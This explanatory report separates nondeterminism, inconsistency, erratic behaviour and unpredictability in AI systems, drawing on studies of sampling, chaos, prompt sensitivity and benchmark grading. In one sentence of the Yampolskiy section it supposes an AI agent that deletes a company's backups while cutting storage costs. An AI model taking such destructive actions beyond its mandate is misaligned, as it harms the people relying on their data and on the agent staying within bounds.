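# Unpredictability, inconsistency and nondeterminism in AI system outputs, and what each means for testing and assurance

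## What do unpredictable, inconsistent and nondeterministic mean?

Engineers call a system deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same inputs, and nondeterministic if it can give different ones. A system is inconsistent if someone has repeated a request and seen the output vary. It is unpredictable for a particular person if that person, with the information and effort available, cannot anticipate what it will do or whether it will succeed. Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat the three words as synonyms, which causes problems in testing and in assurance, the work of giving people justified grounds for relying on a system in a stated use. In testing, for example, repeating a request fifty times may reveal that a system is inconsistent, but this does not show how it would answer a slightly different request.

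A customer asks an insurer's chatbot on Monday whether her policy covers a flooded basement, and gets the answer yes. She asks again on Tuesday and gets the answer no. Perhaps she worded the question differently, and the chatbot, which would answer either wording the same way every time, is sensitive to changes in wording that should not matter. Perhaps the program picks its words partly at random, so that even an identical question can get a different reply. Or perhaps nothing in it is random, but the reply also depends on a document search, a filter and a server shared with other customers, and one of them was in a different state on Tuesday. The customer cannot tell which explanation is right, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Turning off the random choice of words, for example, does not make the chatbot less sensitive to wording.

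### How a language model produces text

Most chatbots run on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it processes all the text so far (the operator's instructions, the customer's question, and any reply already generated) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, with higher scores for likelier continuations. The software around the model turns these scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

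A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If token $i$ has the score $\ell_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the highest-scoring token more likely (87%, 12% and 2%), and raising it to 2 makes that token less likely (51%, 31% and 19%). At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most probable tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, such as 90%.

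Small chances of choosing a less likely token add up over a long reply. If the most likely token has a 99% chance at every step, a 100-token reply will consist entirely of most likely tokens only about 37% of the time. Choosing a different token also changes the text from which the model computes all later scores, so two replies that diverge at the tenth word may end up with little in common.

Sampling is the only step in this cycle that uses a random number. With sampling off, a language model should therefore produce the same output each time it is given the same prompt, and in a simple setting it does. Bakshi (2025), in *The Term “Non-Deterministic” and LLMs*, gave a small open model the same opening words 100 times with sampling off and got the same sixteen-word continuation every time. That test used only one prompt and ran one request at a time. On a commercial server, which processes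 many customers' requests together, the results of the arithmetic can differ slightly between runs.

### One notation for the whole problem

Write the output of a system as

$$y = f(x, s, z)$$

Here $x$ is the recorded request, which is everything the tester sends and writes down, including the question, the instructions that precede it, and any attached files and earlier conversation. The variable $s$ is the configuration the tester holds fixed, such as the model version and the temperature. The variable $z$ is everything else that can affect the output, including the random numbers used in sampling, other traffic on the server, the time of day and the current contents of a search index. A run is one complete execution of the system on one request. Each run has its own $z$, which the tester does not control.

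A system is deterministic if $z$ does not affect the output, so that $f(x, s, z) = f(x, s, z')$ for every request and any two circumstances $z$ and $z'$ that can arise. It is nondeterministic if even one request gives different outputs under two such circumstances.

A tester observes inconsistency by sending a system the same input $x$ several times and finding that at least two of the outputs $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$ differ. If $x$ really was the same each time, the system is nondeterministic. But a nondeterministic system may not show inconsistency in a test. If a system answers "no" once in a thousand runs and "yes" in all the others, ten runs will all give the same answer about 99% of the time.

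Whether two outputs "differ" depends on what the tester compares. If two replies both grant a refund but only one includes an apology, their text differs but the decision is the same. A tester can take $y$ to be the exact text, the decision, or whether the task succeeded, and a system may be inconsistent under the first definition and consistent under the other two. A claim that a system "varies in 30% of cases" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which $y$ varied.

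A system is erratic if two requests, $x$ and $x'$, differ in a way that should not matter, yet $f(x, s, z)$ and $f(x', s, z)$ are very different. The circumstances $z$ are the same for both requests, to keep chance out of the comparison. If nobody can hold $z$ fixed, the tester has to compare the whole spread of outputs for $x$ with the whole spread for $x'$. The definition depends heavily on which differences "should not matter", and that comes from the task, not from mathematics. The legal scholar Kolber separates "smooth" rules, under which gradual changes in the facts produce gradual changes in the outcome, from "bumpy" ones, under which a slight change can tip the result. A lender that approves every applicant above a fixed income has a bumpy rule, but the rule is not erratic, because income is supposed to matter and the jump comes where the lender put it. A lending model would be erratic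 if it reversed its decision because the applicant typed two spaces after a full stop.

### Where the system ends

These definitions can be applied only after somebody has decided what belongs in $x$, what in $s$ and what in $z$. This division is the system boundary, and moving it can make a nondeterministic system deterministic without changing the code. In sampling, for example, computers usually take their random numbers from a generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed. As long as the tester cannot see the seed, it belongs to $z$, and the chatbot is nondeterministic. If the operator lets the tester choose the seed, it moves into $s$, and the same chatbot becomes deterministic, provided nothing else in $z$ has any effect.

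Memory raises the same difficulty. In its guidelines on testing AI-based systems, the international IT standards publisher ISO/IEC (2020) defines a deterministic system as one that always produces the same outputs and final state from a particular set of inputs and a particular starting state. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that recurrent models, which carry an internal state over time, can answer the same input differently at different times. The variation disappears when both the input and the starting state are the same. A chatbot that keeps notes on past conversations works in a similar way. On Tuesday, the insurer's customer may have sent Monday's question to a system that now had Monday's conversation on file.

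Where the system boundary is drawn also determines which variation counts as the system's own. A tester who examines only the language model can leave out the search engine, the filters and the routing between models. The customer gets an answer produced by all of these components together, so for her a different search result is part of what the chatbot does. The supplier and the customer can therefore both be right when he calls the model deterministic and she reports that the service is not.

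Sometimes a tester wrongly believes that a setting is fixed. For example, if the provider replaces the model but keeps its name, the version was always part of $z$, not $s$. *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016), a set of Carnegie Mellon University slides on software testing, describes the assumptions behind this mistake. Many developers assume that they can control the inputs and preconditions, that the system then has one correct result, and that the same test will always yield the same result. When these assumptions fail, the resulting bugs are rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce.

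### Nondeterminism with and without known odds

If $z$ makes a difference, the next question is whether anyone can say how often. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) uses this question to distinguish nondeterminism from stochasticity, which many writers treat as synonyms. The paper defines a process as nondeterministic if it can produce different outputs from the same inputs, and as stochastic if people can also reason about its outcomes with probability theory. Some nondeterministic processes are therefore not stochastic.

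Sampling from a language model is stochastic by design, since the software computes the odds before it draws. Their example of the other sort is PyTorch, a widely used software library for machine learning. When a developer trains a model, PyTorch chooses at run time how to execute the code, and it chooses whatever runs fastest. No designer wrote down a probability for each choice. It falls out of the hardware and software of the moment, and it can alter the result. (PyTorch also has a deterministic mode which, as of 2022, could slow a program considerably.)

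Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with work by Qian and colleagues, who repeatedly trained models with the same procedure, data and software seed. In theory the models should have been identical, but standard measures of fairness varied by up to 12.6% between them, and in some cases one model met a US legal threshold for fairness that another failed. Whether the system is deterministic again depends on where its boundary lies. On this account, each finished model is deterministic, because it gives the same applicant the same credit score every time, but the training procedure is not. An applicant's score is therefore partly a matter of luck if the system includes the training, but not if the system is only the model.

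Cooper and colleagues accept that people can try to estimate probabilities by running a program a thousand times and counting the results, whatever the source of the variation, but argue that nothing guarantees sound conclusions. The reason seems to be that the counts are a guide to future results only if the conditions that matter stay the same. A thousand tosses of a coin are a guide to the next thousand because those conditions do not change. A thousand requests to a server on a quiet Sunday are a guide to Monday morning only if traffic has no effect on the answers, and the tester does not know whether it does. On this reading, "stochastic" describes how well people understand $z$ as much as it describes $z$ itself, and a system can move from one category to the other when an engineer works out where the variation comes from.

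### Unpredictable to whom

Determinism, inconsistency and erratic behaviour are all defined in terms of $f$ and its inputs. Unpredictability also depends on who is observing the system. An engineer who has the code and a few hours to study it may be able to predict an output that a customer using the same system cannot.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, give two reasons why an observer may fail to predict a system. The observer may have seen too little of it, which they call epistemic uncertainty, or the system may behave randomly, which they call aleatory uncertainty. More observation removes only epistemic uncertainty. Someone who understands perfectly how a die works still cannot predict the next throw. They add that a completely deterministic system is in theory fully predictable, because an observer could watch it in every possible context beforehand.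 This is no help in practice with a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ possible requests of fifty tokens each, and nobody will observe more than a tiny fraction of them.

How predictable a system feels can differ from how well people can predict it. Schuff and colleagues showed participants twenty outputs of a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to guess its labels for new sentences. Some participants saw versions with added random noise. More noise made the guesses worse, but it did not make the program feel less predictable to participants. Each noisy version had only 25 participants, so the study could have missed a modest drop in that feeling. Still, a lack of complaints from users looks like poor evidence that a system is predictable.

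It also matters what the observer is trying to predict. Few people who ask a chatbot for a speech want to know every word in advance, but they do need to know whether it will be any good. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally treats predictability in this narrower sense, as anticipating success, safety or some other measurable sign that a system has done its job. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. A passenger can forecast the first system's trips well by knowing how winding the road is, and the second's by knowing how foggy it is. The others need more complicated forecasts, and the failures of the last two may have no pattern at all. Despite the equal averages, a passenger would much rather ride in one of the first two.

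Some practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described this as the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. Eight right answers in ten would be a usable rate if people knew which two were wrong. If they don't know and have no reliable way to check, they have to treat all ten as suspect.

### Four simple systems

The properties come apart most clearly in systems much simpler than a language model.

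| System | Deterministic? | Inconsistent on repetition? | Erratic? | Who can predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, given the temperature and its present state | No | No | Anyone who knows the settings |
| Cryptographic hash | Yes | No | Yes, for a user to whom a tiny edit should not matter | Anyone who runs the function; nobody by inspection |
| Coin with known odds | No; it is stochastic | Yes | No | Nobody for one toss; anyone for the share of heads in many |
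| Chatbot that rewords one decision | In its decision, yes; in its wording, no | In its wording only | No | Anyone who knows the rule, as to the decision; nobody, as to the words |

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature last crossed. A tester who records only the temperature will find the thermostat inconsistent, but will find it deterministic if they also record whether the heating was already on.

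A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of digits, which programs use to identify the text. The widely used SHA-256 always gives the same 256 binary digits for the same text, but changing a single comma flips about half of them. The designers wanted this because it stops anyone from working backwards to the text. A user who considers the comma immaterial, however, would find the system very erratic. Whether the hash is predictable depends on the observer. Someone with a computer can calculate it in well under a millisecond, while someone who has only the text and long experience of earlier hashes can do no better than guess.

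The coin is the opposite case. The same toss, described in the same words, can come up heads one time and tails the next, so the coin is both nondeterministic and inconsistent. It is not erratic, because changing how someone asks for the toss doesn't change the odds. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but 1,000 tosses will very probably produce between 469 and 531 heads, which is predictable enough for a casino's business.

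The chatbot in the last row applies a fixed refund rule but words its reply differently each time. It would fail a test that compares replies character by character on every run, but would always pass one that checks only the decision. A customer who wants her money back cares about the decision. A law firm that has approved the exact wording of a notice would be right to reject the same chatbot.

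So a deterministic system can be erratic, and a nondeterministic one can be predictable for most purposes. The only fixed connection in the table is that a system whose outputs vary for the same recorded request must be nondeterministic.

### Other meanings in circulation

Standards bodies, metrologists and language-model researchers have attached their own meanings to these words, and some of the meanings clash.

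The AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) covers reliability and predictability in separate clauses, as two parts of trustworthiness. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* restates the standard's definition of predictability as a property that allows stakeholders to make reliable assumptions about the outcome. This is close to the meaning used here, which also refers to the people making the predictions. The main difference is that the standard assigns the property to the system, and leaves open whether a system counts as predictable when only some stakeholders can make reliable assumptions.

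A related ISO/IEC specification on trustworthiness, quoted in *Update Opacity* (2026), defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. This definition doesn't require identical outputs, so the chatbot that rewords its refund decisions is reliable if the requirement is a correct decision. A thermostat with a broken switch that never turns the heating on is deterministic, consistent and predictable, but not reliable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also separates predictability from reliability, because a failure can be predictable. Other frameworks combine these ideas. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) describes a reliable system as one that performs "consistently, accurately, and predictably". A tester who found that a system didn't meet this description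 would still have to say in which of the three respects it failed. From here on, this report uses "reliable" in the narrower sense of performing as required.

Lawyers and policy researchers tend instead to use "unpredictability" too broadly. Fernández Llorca and colleagues stress, correctly, that a "frozen" system, one that has stopped learning, can be as unpredictable as one that keeps changing. But they use the word for both abrupt jumps in the output after almost imperceptible changes in the input and different answers to the same input from a different internal state. Here, the jumps count as erratic behaviour, and the different answers count as nondeterminism for a tester who has not recorded the state. Either may leave an observer unable to predict the system, but they need different tests.

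Measurement science has more exact terms, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues also give. A measurement is repeatable if the same team obtains it again on several trials, using the same procedure and instrument under the same conditions in the same place. It is replicable if a different team obtains it with the same procedure and instrument, and reproducible if a different team obtains it with a different instrument in a different place. In the notation above, repeatability requires agreement when $x$ and $s$ stay fixed and the laboratory controls as much of $z$ as it can, while reproducibility lets nearly everything around the measurement change. All three definitions ask for agreement "with stated precision", so the results need not be identical. AI testers could usefully do the same by stating in advance how far two outputs may differ before they count as different, which would deal with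 the chatbot that rewords its decisions. In these terms, inconsistency is a failure of repeatability at a stated precision.

"Consistency" is the word most likely to mislead. Some research on language models calls a model consistent if it gives the same answer to paraphrases of a question, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?" and "Hamlet was written by whom?". One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* similarly wanted a system in which "if I change the input slightly, you change the output slightly". But a paraphrase is a different $x$, so even a deterministic system can fail the paraphrase test on every attempt. Other systems may give different answers even when the wording is fixed. In this report, "inconsistency" always refers to differences between answers when the same request is repeated, and disagreement between paraphrases counts as erratic behaviour. Answers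 that contradict each other, as when a model agrees both that Anna is taller than Ben and that Ben is taller than Anna, are called "logical inconsistency", and a deterministic model can repeat them word for word every time.

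## How can a deterministic model behave erratically?

A deterministic system can produce very different outputs from two nearly identical inputs. Cryptographic hashes are designed to do this. It can also happen unintentionally, when a system repeatedly applies a rule to its own output and each round enlarges the differences from the last. Mathematicians call the pure form of this deterministic chaos, and repeating one line of arithmetic can produce it.

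### A gap that doubles

A simple model takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1, replaces it with $4x(1-x)$, and repeats. Starting from 0.2, the first three steps give 0.64, 0.9216 and about 0.289. No step is random, so everyone who starts from 0.2 and calculates exactly gets the same sequence. The table compares this sequence with one that starts from 0.2000001.

| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.2000001 | Gap |
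|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000000 | 0.2000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 0.147837 | 0.147927 | 0.000091 |
| 12 | 0.999938 | 0.999930 | 0.000008 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.710 | 0.110 |
| 22 | 0.967 | 0.579 | 0.388 |
| 23 | 0.126 | 0.975 | 0.849 |

While the two paths are close together, each step multiplies the gap between them by about $4|1-2x|$. This factor is nearly 4 when $x$ is close to 0 or 1, and nearly 0 when $x$ is close to one half. The gap is so small at step 12 because the first path passes through 0.504 at step 11. Over a long path the factors average out to a doubling per step, so the gap after $n$ steps is roughly $10^{-7} \times 2^n$. For step 23 this formula gives 0.84, and the actual gap is 0.85. The gap can't keep doubling after that because both numbers stay between 0 and 1. If the initial gap were ten times smaller, the paths would separate only three or four steps later, so knowing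 the starting point more precisely helps little.

The general definition, as Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) give it in *Chaos in reason*, has the gap $\delta$ between two nearby states growing exponentially with time:

$$|\delta_t| \approx |\delta_0|\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. In a chaotic system it is positive, and the path never settles into a repeating cycle. In the example above, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

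### What carries over to generated text

A language model also works on its own output, since it feeds each token back in. But a single pass through the network ends after a fixed number of layers (32 in Meta's Llama-3-8B), each with its own weights, instead of repeating indefinitely. Choosing a token also discards almost all the numerical detail, whereas the $4x(1-x)$ example carries every difference into the next step. If a small disturbance changes every score slightly but the same token still scores highest, the visible text does not change.

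A small disturbance usually matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the insurer's chatbot has written "Your policy" and gives "covers" a score of 12.003 and "excludes" a score of 12.001. With sampling off, the software picks "covers". A disturbance that lowers the first score by 0.003 makes it pick "excludes" instead. The model then generates the rest of the reply from text that says the policy excludes something, and may well explain the exclusion fluently. If "covers" had been ahead by a full point, the same disturbance would not have changed the choice. If one token in a hundred is close enough to flip, a 500-token reply contains about five places where a disturbance could change the wording, though many such changes are harmless, such as "large" instead of "big".

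Jaca and colleagues observed this in a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They turned sampling off, made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, and compared the resulting texts. In roughly 90% of the pairs, the two texts began with identical tokens, and the difference between the model's internal states sometimes shrank during this stretch. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

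They also tested how the nudge's effect survives until the texts separate, by limiting how much earlier text the model could use. When each token could draw only on itself, the texts never separated. They didn't separate at intermediate window sizes either, because identical text filled the window and pushed the nudged prompt out of it. With a large window, the texts did separate, after a delay.

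Jaca and colleagues take these results as signs of chaos. The sensitivity is clear, but the results only loosely resemble the arithmetic example. The distance between the texts grew in jumps, and exponential curves generally fitted it badly. The researchers accept that this prevents a robust overall estimate of $\lambda$. Within a single pass, the disturbance grew in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones.

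### Disturbances at the limit of precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a model cannot register changes below a certain size. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied how two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, behave near that limit. They added tiny disturbances to the numbers representing a prompt and measured the change in each model's final internal state, from which it computes the token scores.

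They found three regimes. Below a threshold of around $10^{-10}$ in the case they mapped most closely, rounding wipes out the disturbance and the output is identical to the last bit. Above the threshold, rounding errors dominate, and the disturbance grows by a similar amount whatever its direction. With much larger disturbances, such as 0.1, the change in the input outweighs the rounding errors, and the response depends on the direction of the change, as the standard theory predicts. Using more or fewer digits moved the boundaries between the regimes, but all three regimes remained.

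The instability measure is the change in the output divided by the change in the input, taken over many consecutive tiny steps. Its median was exactly zero for both models, while its mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. These figures are consistent with most steps changing nothing and a few causing a sudden jump. For example, if 999 steps have no effect and one step of $10^{-12}$ moves the output by $10^{-5}$, the median is zero and the mean is 10,000, although the output has hardly moved. The measured outputs also moved little, with the largest total shift between 0.0001 and 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the leading token's average lead over the runner-up did not visibly change. The large means therefore mostly reflect how small the steps were and are weak evidence that the text would change.

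Near a tie between the two leading tokens, however, the token that wins for one internal representation is a poor guide to the winner for another almost identical to it. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", altered its internal representation until the top two tokens had almost equal scores, and then tried a fine grid of further disturbances, none larger than $10^{-8}$ along either axis. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, and a map of the winners was speckled, with some 800 separate patches.

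But this tie was artificial. Normally, one answer for the capital of France should rank clearly ahead of the others. The disturbances were artificial too, as no user can change a prompt by $10^{-10}$. Rounding on a server can produce differences of about that size, so the result matters for identical requests, but it is weak evidence of how a model responds to a reworded question. The evidence also comes from small models and few prompts, with 100 per dataset for Llama and only 10 for GPT-OSS. Islam and colleagues also blame numerical instability for failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of cooperating agents, but they did not test any such system.

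### A loop that can be chaotic

Ordinary generation differs from the arithmetic example because the model's output is reduced to a single token at each step. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed that choice. His loop instead feeds back an average of all the tokens' numerical representations, weighted by their probabilities. The prompt stays fixed and each average replaces the last, so the text never gets longer. Small differences can then pass from one step to the next, and the loop can be chaotic in nearly the full sense of the word. Depending on the temperature and on a constant that Jones added to the model's internal state, the loop either repeated a phrase such as "is it is it" or continued without a detectable cycle. He found both behaviours even in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

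Jones then ran a model with half a billion parameters twice in each of 448 settings, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations into batches, which slightly changes the rounding. At high numerical precision, 190 of the 192 chaotic loops drifted more than 1% apart, while 182 of the 192 repeating ones stayed together. The other 64 settings fitted neither label. The most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the repeating ones. In a control planned in advance, Jones kept the shapes of the matrices fixed so that the computer did the arithmetic the same way both times, and all 448 pairs of runs were identical to the last bit.

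In the control, repeating a chaotic loop under the same conditions gave the same result, so the loops were deterministic. The variation between runs came from differences in batching, which chaos enlarged. Making a system deterministic therefore removes the variation between runs but leaves the system sensitive to any change in the input.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary chatbots. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue that chaotic dynamics amplify rounding noise in language models generally, but their letter contains no new measurements. Jones compared the two kinds of generation on 256 school mathematics problems. Changing the batch size altered 21% of the answers from Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds back averages of this kind, but only 2.3% of the answers from ordinary generation with sampling off. However, Soft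 Thinking solved at most 30% of the problems, against 89% for ordinary generation, and it was almost as unstable (17.6%) when it fed back only the most probable token. Some of the instability may therefore have arisen because the procedure was working badly.

A chaotic loop also did not independently predict a wrong answer. On multiplication problems, the model was 7.1 points less accurate when the prompt produced a chaotic loop, but the difference disappeared once Jones controlled for problem difficulty.

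### Changes that a user could make

A user who adds a space or rewords a question changes the input by far more than $10^{-10}$, and whether a system is erratic depends on how it responds to changes like these. The best-known early result comes from Sclar and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2023. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) recounts their finding that formatting alone, such as spacing, separators and the order of the answer options, could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is now mostly of historical interest.

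*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using four kinds of alteration: typos and spacing errors, extra characters such as quotation marks and blank lines, irrelevant context such as a persona, and paraphrases of the question. In checks by people and a language model, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging variant of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

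| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding hurt the two commercial models much less than the small Llama, but typos and spacing errors hurt all four models about equally. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step made it more accurate overall, but only reduced the average loss from the worst word-level errors from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A single kind of change was also enough to alter the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, which is a problem for anyone choosing a model from a league table.

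These losses are probably somewhat too high. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so the losses also reflect ordinary variation between runs, and picking the worst of several variants tends to pick unlucky runs. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and the model might do better with more.

Other recent results on changing the prompt range from no visible effect to a very large one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports tests of eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using no special prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format. No model showed a significant difference overall, and the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were equivalent to within two points. Leading models got 97% to 99% of the questions right, so there was little room for a difference. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a much larger effect for GPT-5.4. With a standard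 prompt containing worked examples, the model scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all five. When one task was retested with a simpler prompt, GPT-5.4 got 143 of 154 cases (93%) right.

Wording may matter more in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) used six wordings of a request to imagine a creature and scored how far the results departed from familiar forms. GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 depending on the wording, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. Claude scored higher on the original wording, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher on two of the others. Part of this spread is chance, because there were only ten responses to each new wording.

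Near-ties probably explain some of these changes as well. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a Gemini model to assign each of 1,000 work tasks a level of exposure to automation, then repeated this with three paraphrases of the instructions. At least 96% of the tasks stayed within one step of their original level. But when the study reduced the levels to "exposed" or "not exposed", between 11% and 16% of the labels changed, because a small shift in the model's judgement can reverse the label of a task near the threshold.

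### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading?

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) tested three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 677 school mathematics problems, with sampling off. Changing the names in the problems or the format of the numbers, for example from "60%" to "60 percent", turned right answers into wrong ones on between 28.8% and 45.1% of the problems. In Mistral-7B, the most sensitive model, reformatting the numbers did so on 63.1%. A model's score can also fall because the program that marks its answers fails to recognise a correct one.

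Han and colleagues traced the effect of this small change inside the networks by working out which token each model would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In Mistral-7B, the internal difference between the original and altered problems was, by the last layer, nearly ten times as large for problems that flipped as for those that did not. This fits the idea that the network amplifies small differences. But the researchers took each answer from whatever followed a fixed marker in the reply. A model given "5 dollars" in the problem may answer "18 dollars" instead of "18", and a strict marking program could reject that even if the number is right. The internal states would differ in that case too, so tracing them does not show whether the arithmetic went wrong.

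Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each, and marked the answers by two methods. In the conventional method, the program marks multiple-choice questions by picking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a reply. This pick depends on how the template labels the options. In the second method, another language model read each reply and decided whether it matched the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model did the marking, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the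 average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

This result depends on whether the marking recognises a right answer in an unexpected form, not on whether a language model does the marking. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, and it measured about as little sensitivity as the model did.

Later work has found similar faults. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), adding five worked examples to the prompt seemed to ruin Llama 3.3 70B's performance on a classification task. The genuine decline was about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score fell by another 0.53 because the program failed to read the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test whose instructions contained a placeholder that four of ten models misinterpreted. Some returned nothing,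 and one copied the placeholder. Removing it restored valid answers from all four. Here the models did respond badly to the prompt, but their scores were a poor measure of their security knowledge.

A model that marks answers can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on choosing the better of two responses, using two sets of instructions with the same meaning. One model's majority verdict was the same under both sets for eight of the ten questions, and the other's for seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a key. Hua and colleagues only checked answers against a key, and their results barely changed when they switched to a different marking model.

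Better marking does not solve the whole problem, because a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. If a new template turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Only 73% of the questions were answered either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The figure was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for graduate-level science. Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable for someone comparing average scores. But the insurer's customer has only one question, and these figures suggest the model could easily answer it correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another.

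The risk is greater if someone deliberately searches for wording that causes errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead other models to answer it wrongly. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but still failed on some questions when judged by their worst answer across several paraphrases. For a company whose customers word their questions in thousands of ways, the worst case may matter more than the average.

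Even with good marking, a tester has to separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) compared prompt formats for electricity network calculations. One format was best for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 test cases, and a different one was best on a new set of 100. The researchers ran each case only once, so they could not tell whether the new cases were harder or the first ranking was luck.

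## Who can predict an AI system, and how is predictability measured?

Whether an AI system is predictable depends on who is predicting it, what they want to know, and how much time, data and computing power they can use. With an insurer's chatbot, for example, one of the following three forecasts may be easy while the other two are impossible. A customer wants to know whether the chatbot's next answer will be right. A lawyer who must approve the wording wants to know exactly what it will write. The complaints department needs only the error rate. If it knows that about 300 of next month's 10,000 answers will be wrong, it can hire enough staff without knowing which 300.

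### Predicting the move and predicting the result

Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI* that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would make on any given turn. They could predict only that it would try to win. Today's chess engines are much stronger than any human player, so it is also safe to predict that an engine will beat a grandmaster, but hardly anyone could say in advance how.

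Yampolskiy argues that observers cannot exactly predict a system smarter than they are, and offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

Yampolskiy's argument only rules out predicting every decision exactly, and he accepts that people may still do better than chance. It also assumes that a person has to work out the decisions by thinking. Someone with a copy of a deterministic chess engine can predict its next move by running the copy, even if they play chess badly. Yampolskiy notes that for some programs there is no quicker method than running them, but the obstacle is then a lack of computing resources rather than the gap in intelligence.

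It is also unclear how often anyone needs to know the exact decisions. Yampolskiy quotes writers who hold that as a program becomes more capable, observers grow less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome. This idea is known as "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. Predicting only the outcome works well for chess, where the rules settle what winning means and a surprising move does no harm outside the game. It works less well elsewhere because, as Yampolskiy says, most routes to a goal have unwanted side effects. A company that tells an AI agent to cut its storage costs may correctly forecast that the costs will fall without foreseeing that the agent will delete the backups.

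### Unpredictability as the error that remains

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* combines the predictor, the target and the budget in one formula. The target $V$ is the "validity" of an outcome, which in the simplest case is 1 if the outcome is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The history $H$ contains the current request, system and user, along with earlier requests, outputs and results. Given this history, an acceptable outcome has some true probability $p(V=1 \mid H)$, which nobody sees. A predictor $\hat p$ estimates it. The unpredictability is

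$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ S\big(\hat p(V \mid H),\, v\big) \right]$$

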